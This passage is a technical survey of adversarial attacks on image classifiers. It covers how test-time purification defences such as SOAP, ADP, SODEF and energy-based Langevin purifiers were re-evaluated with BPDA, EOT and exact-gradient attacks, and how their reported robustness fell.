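- If random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the budget, finds an adversarial example that gradient attacks missed, the image is not robust.
- If a larger budget does not increase the success rate, the budget was not what held the attack back.

Samangouei and colleagues' published results already showed two of these symptoms. They ran white-box and black-box versions of the same FGSM attack, with the same budget and search settings. In the black-box version, the attacker trained a substitute classifier from 150 images and the target's answers to queries. On MNIST, their four classifiers kept between 95.6% and 98.9% accuracy under the white-box attack and between 88.4% and 93.6% under the black-box attack, which was stronger on every classifier. The gap was far wider on Fashion-MNIST,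 where one classifier kept 87.9% under the white-box attack and 47.9% under the stronger of two black-box attacks.

The other symptom was that the Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed even though it had no limit on the size of the perturbation. Every classifier behind Defense-GAN kept more than 91% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues concluded from the attack's low success rate that unrolling the search had broken the gradients. A reader of the Defense-GAN paper could have drawn the same conclusion before anyone had built a better attack.

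### Purifiers that move the image further

BPDA with the identity relies on g(x) ≈ x, so defenders tried to design transformations that violate this approximation. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) requires such a transformation to preserve the classifier's predictions, produce an output far from its input, behave randomly and have no derivative.

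A defence whose output is far from its input is not necessarily safe from BPDA, because an attacker may find a better replacement than the identity for the backward pass. Suppose a defence mirrors every image from left to right and uses a classifier that recognises mirrored images. The output is far from the input pixel by pixel, and using the identity on the backward pass would send each part of the gradient to the wrong side of the picture. An attacker who has read the code would use the mirror operation instead and obtain the exact gradient. Qiu and colleagues expected attackers to look for better replacements, and relied on randomness to prevent this.

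Their main defence combines two operations. The first is a variant of JPEG compression called feature distillation, which has no usable derivative. The second randomly stretches and squeezes the cells of a grid laid over the image, so that pixels move or drop out. They tested the defence on 100 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. The attacker had to make the defended classifier give a specific wrong label, within a normalised ℓ2 budget of 0.05. Under BPDA combined with EOT, the attacker succeeded on 7% of the images, and accuracy was 58%. The classifier gave the remaining 35% a wrong label other than the target. If any wrong label had counted as a success, the attack's success rate would have been 42%, although the defended classifier already mislabelled about 5% of the images without an attack.

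Qiu and colleagues then broke the defence themselves with what they call a semi-brute-force attack. The attacker ignores the compression, computes gradients through the random distortion with EOT, and checks after each round whether the resulting image still works after compression. The attack succeeded on 40% of the images after 50 rounds and on 90% after 10,000 rounds, or nearly 20 hours, by which point accuracy had fallen to 8%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest attacks succeed less than 7% of the time, even after dozens of GPU hours.

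They considered the attack too computationally demanding to be practical, and showed that applying the compression three times kept its success rate below 50% for 10,000 rounds. But demanding more computation is a weak defence against a white-box attacker, and this attack was inefficient. It left the compression out of the gradient computation, which repeats the mistake of replacing an operation on both passes. A natural improvement would be to run the compression on the forward pass, replace only that step with the identity on the backward pass, and differentiate through the distortion as before. BPDA had already reduced compression alone to 10% accuracy in their own comparison. The 8% may therefore overstate the combined defence's robustness, and the triple-compression result mainly shows that an attack does badly when it ignores most of the defence.

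ME-Net, an earlier defence, is another reason to doubt the four requirements. It randomly drops pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs an image from its broad structure. Qiu and colleagues credit it with three of the four properties, including an output far from its input. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, but computed each gradient from a single random draw. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) averaged the gradient over 40 draws. Robust accuracy fell to 13%, according to Qiu and colleagues, while the same classifier with adversarial training and no purifier keeps over 40%. The designers had justified using the identity in BPDA by saying that the transformation stays close to its input. Qiu and colleagues disagree, so even whether g(x) ≈ x can be a matter of judgement.

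*FenceBox* (2020), a toolkit of image transformations for defending classifiers, includes the random distortion and describes it as a method first proposed to invalidate BPDA.

Other defenders kept the loop and tested it against stronger versions of BPDA. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a defence that applies many PGD-like steps to each input before classifying it. Its evaluation included BPDA with the identity, averaged over 500 samples, and a version that replaced the loop's non-differentiable operations with smooth ones. The defence withstood both attacks only when the loop had enough steps. As with Defense-GAN, the longer loop may have made the defence more robust or only made the attacker's approximation worse.

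## Nine test-time defences re-evaluated together in 2022

Researchers kept proposing defences that run an iterative computation on every input. By 2021, their general argument was that an attacker optimises a new perturbation for each image, while an adversarially trained classifier stays fixed after training. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model should optimise at test time too. One of their co-authors, David Wagner, had helped to break the ICLR 2018 defences. Another, Evan Shelhamer, joined Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal, Thomas Brunner and two others to test how well such defences work.

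In 2022, Croce and colleagues attacked nine recent test-time defences. All nine were less robust than reported, and for four of them the attacks cut robust accuracy by more than half. They also compared each defence with its static model, which is the same classifier without the test-time loop. When the static model was already robust, the loop never made it more robust.

### Purifying the input or adapting the model

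Croce and colleagues divide these defences into input purification and model adaptation. At test time, model adaptation changes the classifier's weights or activations (the values one layer passes to the next) and leaves the image unchanged. Seven of the nine defences purify the input and two adjust activations.

The defences are built from up to four components. All nine use an iterative algorithm, which takes between one and 40 gradient steps. Seven use an auxiliary network, three use randomness, and one uses additional images. The components a defence uses determine which attacks are available against it.

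The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. It also gives the time each defence takes for one classification, as a multiple of the static model's time.

| Defence | What it changes at test time | Cost | Reported | Re-measured | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Activations, by solving a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
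| Closed-loop control | Activations, by adding small corrections | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Input, to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Input, to raise confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Input, to make two altered copies get the same scores | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Input, to look clean to a discriminator network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
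| AID-purifier | Input, to look clean to a discriminator network | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive reversal | Input, to restore the structure of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | Input, by adding noise and denoising | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The closed-loop control paper claimed 50%, and the 34.5% listed here comes from Croce and colleagues' attempt to reproduce that result. They also ran contrastive reversal on batches of 50 images instead of 512 so that it would fit on one graphics card. The smaller batches may have weakened the defence.

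SOAP, ADP, SODEF and the anti-adversary defence each failed for a different reason and needed a different attack.

### SOAP and the path of the purified image

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced SOAP, which works like PGD in reverse: it changes the image to lower an auxiliary loss that requires no label. In the version that Croce and colleagues tested, the purifier makes two altered copies of the image, a₁(x) and a₂(x), and measures how far apart the classifier's scores for them are:

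$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \| f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x)) \|_2 .$$

Shi and colleagues trained the classifier on this loss and the usual one together. They expected a perturbation that changes the classification to also reduce the agreement between the copies, so that restoring the agreement would restore the label. Because the attacker's budget is unknown, the purifier takes five steps under each of eleven purification budgets and keeps the image with the lowest auxiliary loss. With two copies per step, this takes 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

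Shi and colleagues obtained the reported 51.02% by computing FGSM examples on the static model and then passing them to SOAP. FGSM was often stronger than PGD in their experiments, which is a symptom of obfuscated gradients. They also attacked the classification and auxiliary losses together, and reported that SOAP withstood this attack.

Each purification step already contains a gradient, so differentiating through the loop exactly would require second derivatives. Croce and colleagues used BPDA instead, but did not take the classifier's gradient only at the final purified image, x_K. They averaged the gradients at the images along the way:

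$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = x_k} .$$

The attacker then changes the input in the direction that tends to cause misclassification along the whole path, not just at its end. With this gradient, 1,000 iterations of APGD reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%, compared with a clean accuracy of 83.7%.

SOAP's auxiliary loss probably makes it especially vulnerable to this attack. The loss measures whether the two copies get the same scores, not whether the scores are right. If the classifier confidently mislabels an early image on the path, both copies may get the same wrong label. The auxiliary loss is then already low, and its gradient does little to push the image back towards the correct class.

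### ADP and the gradient that BPDA threw away

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) introduced Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), a defence designed to need far fewer steps than earlier energy-based models, which typically took more than 1,000. ADP uses a network that estimates an image's score, the gradient of its log-probability, which points towards more probable images. Training adds Gaussian noise to clean images and teaches the network to point back to the originals.

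ADP first adds noise of its own and then follows the score s for up to ten steps:

$$x_0 = x + \xi, \quad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha_{i-1}\, s(x_{i-1}) .$$

ADP chooses each step size α from how quickly the score changes near the current image. It runs the whole procedure ten times with different noise and returns the class with the highest average probability. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. Yoon and colleagues reasoned that noise this large would mask the perturbation, and that a noisy image would resemble the network's training data. They acknowledged that ADP without the initial noise was vulnerable to a strong attack that estimated the gradient of the full purification process.

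With the noise, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 69.71% under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, PGD with BPDA and EOT. EOT handled the randomness properly, but BPDA treated the ten purification steps as the identity when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues saw that this was unnecessary, because each step is a forward pass through a differentiable network followed by an addition, and ordinary software can differentiate through ten of them. They left only the choice of step size out of the gradient, and including it did not improve the attack.

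The re-evaluation used ten steps of APGD and averaged 200 gradients at each step, for a total of 2,000 purification runs per image. Averaging reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 14. Robust accuracy fell to 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over five classifications of the same adversarial examples. Much of the reported robustness had come from an unsuitable gradient. The identity approximation ignores which parts of a perturbation the score network removes, whereas the attacker can use the exact gradient to find where the purified image can still change.

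Lee and Kim (2023) later tested ADP with plain PGD, EOT and direct backpropagation in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They measured a robust accuracy of 33.48%, compared with 66.91% under BPDA and 59.53% under AutoAttack. The 33.48% figure is close to the 2022 result, which suggests that neither team made a mistake in computing its attack. It is weaker evidence that the true robust accuracy is near 33%, because both teams used the same kind of gradient and could have missed the same adversarial examples.

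Unlike most of the nine defences, ADP makes its static model more robust. That model is an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, and the purifier raises this to about 33%.

### SODEF and the clean images among the adversarial examples

SODEF adapts the model instead of the image. A standard network extracts features, and an extra layer changes them according to a differential equation before the final classification. The equation is designed to have stable equilibrium points, so that features an attacker has slightly altered should converge to the same point as those of the clean image. The SODEF paper added this layer to a classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and reported that robust accuracy rose from 53.69% to 57.76%.

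They had run AutoAttack directly on SODEF, and had also run it on the static TRADES model and transferred the resulting images to SODEF. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and uses them against another. Evaluators often rely on transfer attacks when the target's own gradients are unreliable.

The problem was that AutoAttack's software, by default, returns the original image if the static model already mislabelled it or if no attack succeeded. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who maintain the *RobustBench* leaderboard, list a TRADES classifier of the same architecture with a clean accuracy of about 85%. If AutoAttack fails on 54% of images and about another 15% were misclassified from the start, then about 69 of every 100 "adversarial" images passed to SODEF are unperturbed. The other 31 may also be poor tests, because AutoAttack does not try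 to make the model more confident in its mistake once the label has changed, so a small difference between the two models can be enough to undo the mistake.

Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the static model with three different losses and kept the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled it. On 1,000 test images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% against transferred AutoAttack examples and 52.2% against these high-loss images, compared with 53.9% for the static model. AutoAttack by default discards perturbed images that don't fool the static model, but those close to its decision boundary may already be on the wrong side of SODEF's.

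The same thing happened on a larger network, where SODEF's designers claimed 71.28% robust accuracy, compared with 66.56% for the static model. The transfer attack combined with AutoAttack reduced SODEF's accuracy to 64.20%.

Lee and Kim then attacked SODEF directly. Its designers had computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through the solver's actual steps, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack with this gradient was 49.28%. The transfer attack was a useful check, but it overestimated SODEF's robustness by about three percentage points.

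### The anti-adversary defence and attacks that see only the label

The anti-adversary defence computes the static model's predicted class, takes two gradient steps on the image to make the model more confident in that class, and classifies the result. These steps are intended to cancel attacks that work by lowering the model's confidence.

The defence should never change the static model's prediction. If the static model classifies a perturbed ship as a frog, the defence pushes the input further towards that class. Every adversarial example for the static model therefore also works against the defended one, except in rare cases when a large defence step overshoots. The designers acknowledged that an attacker could transfer adversarial examples from the static model, but left transfer attacks out of the evaluation that produced their 79.2% figure.

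In that evaluation, the defence seemed to gain robustness because it made the model extremely confident almost everywhere. This flattens the loss, which stops PGD. It also hampers Square Attack, which compares the model's scores before and after each change.

A decision-based attack avoids both problems because it needs only the predicted label. Chen and Gu published RayS, a decision-based attack for the ℓ∞ norm, in 2020. RayS moves every colour value by the same amount r, some up and some down. For a given pattern of ups and downs, it uses binary search to find the smallest r that changes the label. It then reverses the direction for a block of values and checks whether the label still changes at the same r. If it does, RayS keeps the new pattern and looks for a smaller r. It starts with large blocks and moves on to smaller ones, and the attack succeeds once r is within the budget.

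The designers had tested decision-based attacks and reported 86.0% accuracy for both the defended and the static model, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. An attack that barely affects an undefended model has probably been misconfigured or stopped too early. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced both models' accuracy to 66.6%.

RayS is a good way to compare the two models, but it tends to overestimate robustness, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had already noted. Transferring APGD examples from the static model lowered both figures to 63.7%. The RobustBench leaderboard lists what appears to be the same static model at 60.04% under AutoAttack. Since the defence inherits the static model's mistakes, its robust accuracy should be no higher than about 60%.

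### Why the static model is the right baseline

The re-measured figures for HD and contrastive reversal are 61.0% and 58.4%, but both defences are built on adversarially trained classifiers that do slightly better without them. The same is true of SODEF and AID-purifier. Reporting only the defended accuracy therefore makes robustness that came from training look like an effect of the test-time loop.

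The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Contrastive reversal is one point below its static model, or ten images in a test of 1,000. HD's result depends on the classifier. Of the three that Croce and colleagues tried, HD was two points lower on one and level on the other two. A better attack on the defended versions could still widen the gap, as Lee and Kim's result for SODEF did, whereas AutoAttack and APGD are already reliable against static models.

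A purifier can weaken a robust classifier because it also changes the image. HD, for example, may change each value by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker. An attacker who knows the purifier's rule can look for an image that the classifier gets right but that the purifier will move across the decision boundary, in effect adding some of the purifier's change to their own. Croce and colleagues observed that HD could cause correctly classified inputs to be misclassified, and expected this to happen most often near the boundary.

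The choice of static model matters even when a defence helps, as AID-purifier did. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, which a longer attack reduced to 25.0%. The static model was unusually weak, since standard adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same data with no extra computation at test time.

ADP also looks less impressive by this standard. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture as ADP's, WideResNet-28-10, and a robust accuracy of 62.76%. That classifier used extra training data, but it labels an image in a single forward pass. ADP takes 176 times as long as its own static model and is about half as robust as the RobustBench classifier.

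### Six recommendations for evaluators

Croce and colleagues turned their experience into a list of steps, which extends an earlier checklist for defences in general.

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other public models. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label, since these may succeed against the defence.
2. Run black-box attacks on the defended and the static model. Square Attack uses scores and RayS uses labels. If the defence does no better under them, its advantage elsewhere may come from damaged gradients.
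3. Attack the full defence with its own gradient wherever possible, using several losses and restarts. ATLD+ takes a single differentiable step, and APGD through that step, with 100 restarts, reduced its accuracy from 65.07% to 12.6%.
4. If the gradient vanishes or does not exist, combine APGD with BPDA and try several replacements for the backward pass, such as the averaged gradient used against SOAP.
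5. Average over any randomness with EOT, or remove it by fixing the random seed. A fixed seed also shows how much the randomness contributes. For contrastive reversal, it lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it beats the generic ones. The designers of contrastive reversal and AID-purifier had tried adaptive attacks that did no better than attacks which ignored the purifier. That is a reason to suspect the attack.

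Closed-loop control shows why the last step is needed. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its corrections, held them fixed, and took the gradient of the final forward pass. The defence's designers had considered adaptive attacks infeasible because they thought an attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero and differentiate through their optimisation, but this method requires neither. With it, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% before, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

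### Whether such defences are worth pursuing

Croce and colleagues called their results disappointing but did not reject test-time defences as a whole. Adapting a model during testing already helps with natural changes such as blur and bad weather, and a defence that can respond to each input has more freedom than a static one. They asked future papers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. They also suggested that this computation could become an advantage if it forces the attacker to do even more.

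Their own attack on ADP gives little support for that hope. It used 2,000 purification runs per image, while one classification uses ten. This 200-to-one ratio is the same as for a 200-step attack on a static classifier, so ADP slowed the attack and the classification by the same factor.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) starts from Yoon and colleagues' method and points out that following the score can lead to an image where the score is zero but which is not especially probable. The score network may also produce such zeros by mistake. Its purifier instead looks for images with a low expected reconstruction error in their neighbourhood.

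RobustBench still excludes most such defences because its rules bar zero gradients, randomness and optimisation loops. Its founders argued that zero gradients force evaluators to use weaker attacks or a custom form of BPDA. They also argued that randomness changes what robust accuracy means, because the predicted label may vary between runs, and that defences with an optimisation loop usually need attack losses designed by hand. The founders accepted that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if a reliable standard evaluation became available. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the 2022 study did not provide one.

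In May 2026, RobustBench's documentation still listed all three exclusions. Slow maintenance may be part of the reason, since in August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, recorded the last change to the code as March of that year. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the RobustBench leaderboard as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

SODEF does appear on the leaderboard, perhaps because it is deterministic and solves a differential equation instead of optimising an explicit objective. Its listed robust accuracy is 64.20%, the figure from the 2022 re-evaluation. It ranks six places below its own static model, which has 66.56%, although its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the static model's.

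## Energy-based purification with 1,500 Langevin steps

Energy-based purifiers before ADP ran for much longer. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020; ICLR 2021) described one that takes 1,500 steps, and reported 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a classifier with no adversarial training. The evaluation used BPDA with the identity function, because backpropagating through 1,500 steps takes too much memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) contains the first published attack on this defence that uses exact gradients. The attack reduced accuracy to 6.08%, but on a retrained version of the purifier.

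### How the purifier works

An energy-based model is a network U that assigns each image a single number, its energy. Probable images have low energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\{-U(x)\} .$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is intractable for images, but the purifier only needs the slope of U, which doesn't depend on Z. Training uses no labels or classifier, and it lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model currently generates.

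To purify an image, the defence repeats the Langevin update:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_{k-1}) + \eta z_k, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the last term adds fresh random noise. The step size η controls both. In theory, a long enough run samples images in proportion to their probability under the model.

*Stochastic Security* attributes the defence's robustness to two properties of these runs. They are memoryless, meaning that each new image depends only on the current one and fresh noise, so the influence of the starting image fades, along with any perturbation in it. An endless run would also erase the image's class, such as "ship". But the runs are also metastable. The energy surface has basins, and a run tends to stay for a long time in the basin where it started, so the image still shows a ship after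 its fine detail has changed. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu settled on 1,500 steps as a compromise between removing the perturbation and keeping the class. Yoon and colleagues also considered the long run the key to successful purification.

Most energy-based models cannot run for 1,500 steps. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) explain in *EBM Life Cycle* that models trained to generate good images in 20 to 200 steps usually produce oversaturated, unrealistic ones if the run continues. The 2021 defence therefore used a training method that kept images stable for 100,000 steps or more. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues found that this was stricter than necessary, and trained purifiers that stay stable for only a few thousand steps.

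An appendix to *Stochastic Security* adds a third idea, which is chaos. Two runs that start from nearly identical images drift apart exponentially, even with the same random noise. The defence uses a noise level just above the point where the Lyapunov exponent becomes positive and this drift begins. The effect of a small change to the input can therefore be hard to predict after 1,500 steps.

Chaos in the Langevin dynamics makes the attacker's calculation harder, but it also amplifies small changes to the input, which is what an attacker wants. Chaos alone therefore does not make a classifier robust. The defence's success depends on whether a permitted perturbation can move an image into the basin of another class.

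### The original evaluation

A single run gives a random answer, so the defence averages the classifier's scores f over H independent runs T(x):

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h), \qquad \hat{x}_h \sim T(x).$$

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu used 150 purification runs for the final prediction, or 225,000 Langevin steps per image. Their attack was PGD with BPDA and EOT. It took 50 steps, averaged each gradient over 15 purification runs, and restarted five times on every test image. At a budget of 8/255, the defence kept 54.90% accuracy, compared with 84.12% on clean images.

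They considered the identity a reasonable approximation for any purifier meant to remove an adversarial signal while preserving the image's main features. The alternative, backpropagating through the Langevin steps, requires second derivatives, as it does for SOAP, and they remark in an appendix that this may itself obfuscate the gradient.

The 2022 follow-up kept the same type of attack. Hill and colleagues reported 56.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and extended the defence to ImageNet, where 200 Langevin steps left 41.8% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. They wrote that adaptive attacks had broken nearly all purifiers and called the 2021 defence a notable exception. To check the ImageNet result, they increased the attack from 50 to 200 steps and averaged over 32 purification runs. Accuracy on 1,600 images was 38%, which they took as a sign that the defence would withstand attackers with more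 resources. But if the identity gives the wrong direction, averaging more runs only estimates that wrong direction more precisely.

### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing lets an attacker backpropagate through all 1,500 steps without storing the energy network's internal values for every step. Tianqi Chen and colleagues described the technique in 2016 as a way to train deep networks with less memory, and Du and colleagues apply it to purifiers.

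1. Run the purifier forwards, one step at a time, without recording the computations inside each step. Store each image x_k and the noise z_k in ordinary computer memory.
2. Classify the purified image, compute the loss, and backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient v with respect to that image.
3. Load the image and noise from the start of the purifier's last step and recompute that one step, this time recording its internal values.
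4. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of the step, which gives the gradient with respect to the image before it. Then delete the internal values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the previous purification step, and continue back to the input.

The result is the gradient that ordinary backpropagation would give, apart from rounding. In symbols, each pass through steps 3 and 4 computes

$$v_{k-1} = J_k^{\top} v_k, \qquad J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_{k-1}).$$

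The noise does not appear in this Jacobian because a Langevin step adds it to the image. Storing the noise ensures that recomputing a step gives the same next image. This is essential if the software stores only some of the images, such as every tenth one, and has to recompute the steps in between.

Graphics memory use stays constant because the card holds the internal values of only one step at a time. The space needed to store the images and noise grows with the number of steps, but only by about 24 kilobytes per step for a CIFAR-10 image. A run of 1,500 steps needs about 37 megabytes, and twenty runs need about 740 megabytes.

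Du and colleagues compared the memory and time used by checkpointing and ordinary backpropagation on one CIFAR-10 image. Checkpointing kept graphics memory use constant but took about twice as long for the same number of steps. Ordinary backpropagation used more memory with every step and no longer fitted on the graphics card after 150 steps, a tenth of the defence's 1,500. In their checks, the two methods' gradients agreed to within about one part in a million to one part in ten million.

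The attack is slow even with checkpointing. With 100 PGD steps, 20 purification runs per step and 1,500 Langevin steps per run, the attacker computes three million Langevin steps for each image, then recomputes and differentiates all of them. This took about 13 minutes per image, and an experiment with 510 images took four and a half days. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about three months.

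### From 49.80% to 6.08%

Du and colleagues used the same 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images throughout. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10 with 95.10% accuracy on these images before purification. For the purifier, they trained a new energy-based model with the architecture of the 2021 model but a smooth activation function. They attacked the defence with exact gradients and with BPDA. Both attacks used 100 steps of PGD, with 20 purification runs per step. They then classified the saved adversarial examples again, averaging over 50 new purification runs.

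Clean accuracy was 84.51%. At a budget of 8/255, BPDA reduced it to 49.80% (254 of 510 images), and exact gradients reduced it to 6.08% (31 images). Both attacks used the same model, images, budget and number of steps, so the gap of nearly 44 points measures how much BPDA's identity approximation weakened the attack. APGD with exact gradients also reduced accuracy to 6.08%, so the result does not depend on the choice of step size.

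The gap was smaller with a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, where accuracy was 73.13% under BPDA and 41.76% under attack with exact gradients. This budget is much tighter, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the limit.

The result also weakens the argument from chaos. If the 1,500 steps had strongly amplified small changes, noise should have dominated the exact gradient, and averaging over 20 runs would not have made it useful. Instead, the averaged gradient was good enough for the attack to succeed on more than nine in ten of the images that the defence classified correctly. Du and colleagues did not measure the new model's Lyapunov exponent, so its runs may be less chaotic than those of the original. But Hill, Mitchell and Zhu had placed the original defence only just inside the chaotic range, where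 differences should grow slowly.

One of the defence's designers probably helped to break it. Mitch Hill and Yuan Du were both at the University of Central Florida when they co-wrote *EBM Life Cycle*. The 2026 paper lists Mitchel Hill of InnoPeak Technology, whose e-mail address uses "Mitch", and Yuan Du. The shared name, co-author and subject make it very likely that the two Hills are the same person, though neither paper contains explicit confirmation.

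### Why the identity is a poor stand-in

Unlike PixelDefend, a Langevin run has no fixed limit on how far it can move a colour value. Without the energy gradient to pull the image back, the random noise from 1,500 steps would accumulate to about √1,500, or 39, times the noise of a single step.

The identity can be a bad approximation of the purifier's derivative even when the purified image looks like the input. As with ADP, it doesn't capture which small changes the purifier removes and which it keeps.

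Although the Jacobian of a single Langevin step is close to the identity, the product of 1,500 of them need not be. Suppose an image has two pixels, and each step shrinks the difference between them by 1% while leaving their sum unchanged. After 1,500 steps, the purifier has reduced any difference to less than a millionth of its original size. Its Jacobian is then almost exactly

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

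Suppose the gradient of the loss at the purified image is (3, −1). BPDA uses this gradient unchanged, so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount α. This changes only the difference between the pixels, which the purifier erases, so the loss does not change. The exact gradient is Jᵀ(3, −1) = (1, 1), so PGD raises both pixels by α. The purifier preserves this change, and the loss rises by 3α − α = 2α.

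In this example, neither more PGD steps nor more purification runs would help BPDA, because the direction it computes is wrong every time. In a real image, the classifier's gradient usually overlaps somewhat with the changes that survive purification. That may be why BPDA still made the classifier mislabel about two in five of the images it had classified correctly.

The same failure occurs with other purifiers that run many steps. Du and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier with 100 denoising steps had 86% accuracy under a BPDA attack but 42% under an attack using exact gradients.

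### The retrained model

The main comparison in the 2026 paper is between 6.08% and the 54.90% reported in 2021, but these figures come from different models. The original energy network used leaky ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. Du and colleagues replaced this function because an exact-gradient attack on the original network would have been no better than BPDA.

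A network built from linear layers and leaky ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its energy surface consists of flat facets that meet at sharp creases. On each facet the slope is constant, so the second derivative is zero and the Jacobian of a Langevin step is exactly the identity matrix:

$$J_k = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\cdot 0 = I .$$

The product of 1,500 identity matrices is the identity, so for this model, backpropagating through the whole purifier gives the same gradient as BPDA with the identity, which skips the purifier on the backward pass. The exception is at the creases, where the derivative is undefined.

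That gradient can still mislead the attacker. Suppose a single pixel x has the V-shaped energy U(x) = |x|, and each step moves it 0.01 towards zero, with no noise. Whether the pixel starts at 0.30 or 0.20, it ends up within 0.01 of zero, so the purifier erases the difference. Yet the computed derivative is 1, because on either side of zero a step shifts neighbouring values by the same amount. The purifier reduces the difference only at the sharp bottom of the V, and the derivative does not capture this. If the bottom is rounded off, the energy curves there and the derivative shrinks as it should.

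The creases also mean that the computed gradient does not capture the measured chaos. If every Jacobian is the identity, the Lyapunov exponent calculated from the Jacobians is exactly zero, so Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's positive exponent must reflect nearby runs that separated after crossing creases at different times. The purifier's gradient did not capture this sensitivity to its input, which makes this a case of shattered gradients. Hill et al.'s remark that second derivatives might obfuscate the gradient was correct for their model.

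The replacement activation, SoftLeakyReLU, rounds off the corner:

$$s(x) = (1-a)\,x + a\sqrt{x^2+e^2} - ae, \qquad a = 0.49,\; e = 0.01 .$$

The function's slope rises smoothly from 0.02 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Its output stays within 0.005 of that of a leaky ReLU with the same two slopes. Its second derivative is 49 at zero, where the leaky ReLU's is undefined, and falls to about 0.05 at an input of 0.1. This tiny change to the function therefore restores the information the attacker needs.

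Du and colleagues also suggest that the small slope of leaky ReLU makes gradients vanish, since 0.05 multiplied by itself over five layers is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This explanation is less convincing because SoftLeakyReLU, which is used in the model they broke, has an even smaller slope for negative inputs. The same calculation gives that model a gradient about a hundred times smaller.

Changing the activation function and retraining could also have made the purifier weaker. The available comparisons give little sign of that.

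| Purifier | Gradient | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, retrained | Exact | Fixed | 84.51% | 6.08% |
| Smooth, retrained | Exact | Adaptive | 85.69% | 6.08% |
| Smooth, retrained | BPDA | Fixed | 84.51% | 49.80% |
| Smooth, retrained | BPDA | Adaptive | 84.51% | 55.10% |
| Original | BPDA | Adaptive | 81.12% | 53.50% |
| Original, as reported in 2021 | BPDA | Fixed | 84.12% | 54.90% |

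Under BPDA with adaptive steps, the two purifiers are 1.6 points apart, which is within the sampling error for 510 images. With fixed steps, the retrained model is about five points worse, but the 2021 figure comes from the full test set and a somewhat different attack. Neither gap is large enough to explain a fall to 6%. However, BPDA is a weak attack on the smooth model, so it might miss a real difference in robustness between the two.

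The original purifier's robust accuracy is therefore still uncertain. The lowest published measurement, 53.50%, comes from an attack that failed badly on a nearly identical model. Du and colleagues leave purifiers with non-smooth activations to future work, but two further attacks would be straightforward. An evaluator could compute adversarial examples on the smooth purifier and transfer them to the original. The evaluator could also run the original network forwards and use the derivatives of SoftLeakyReLU on the backward pass. This is the general form of BPDA, with a much closer replacement than the identity.

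## DiffPure and the approximate gradients used to attack it

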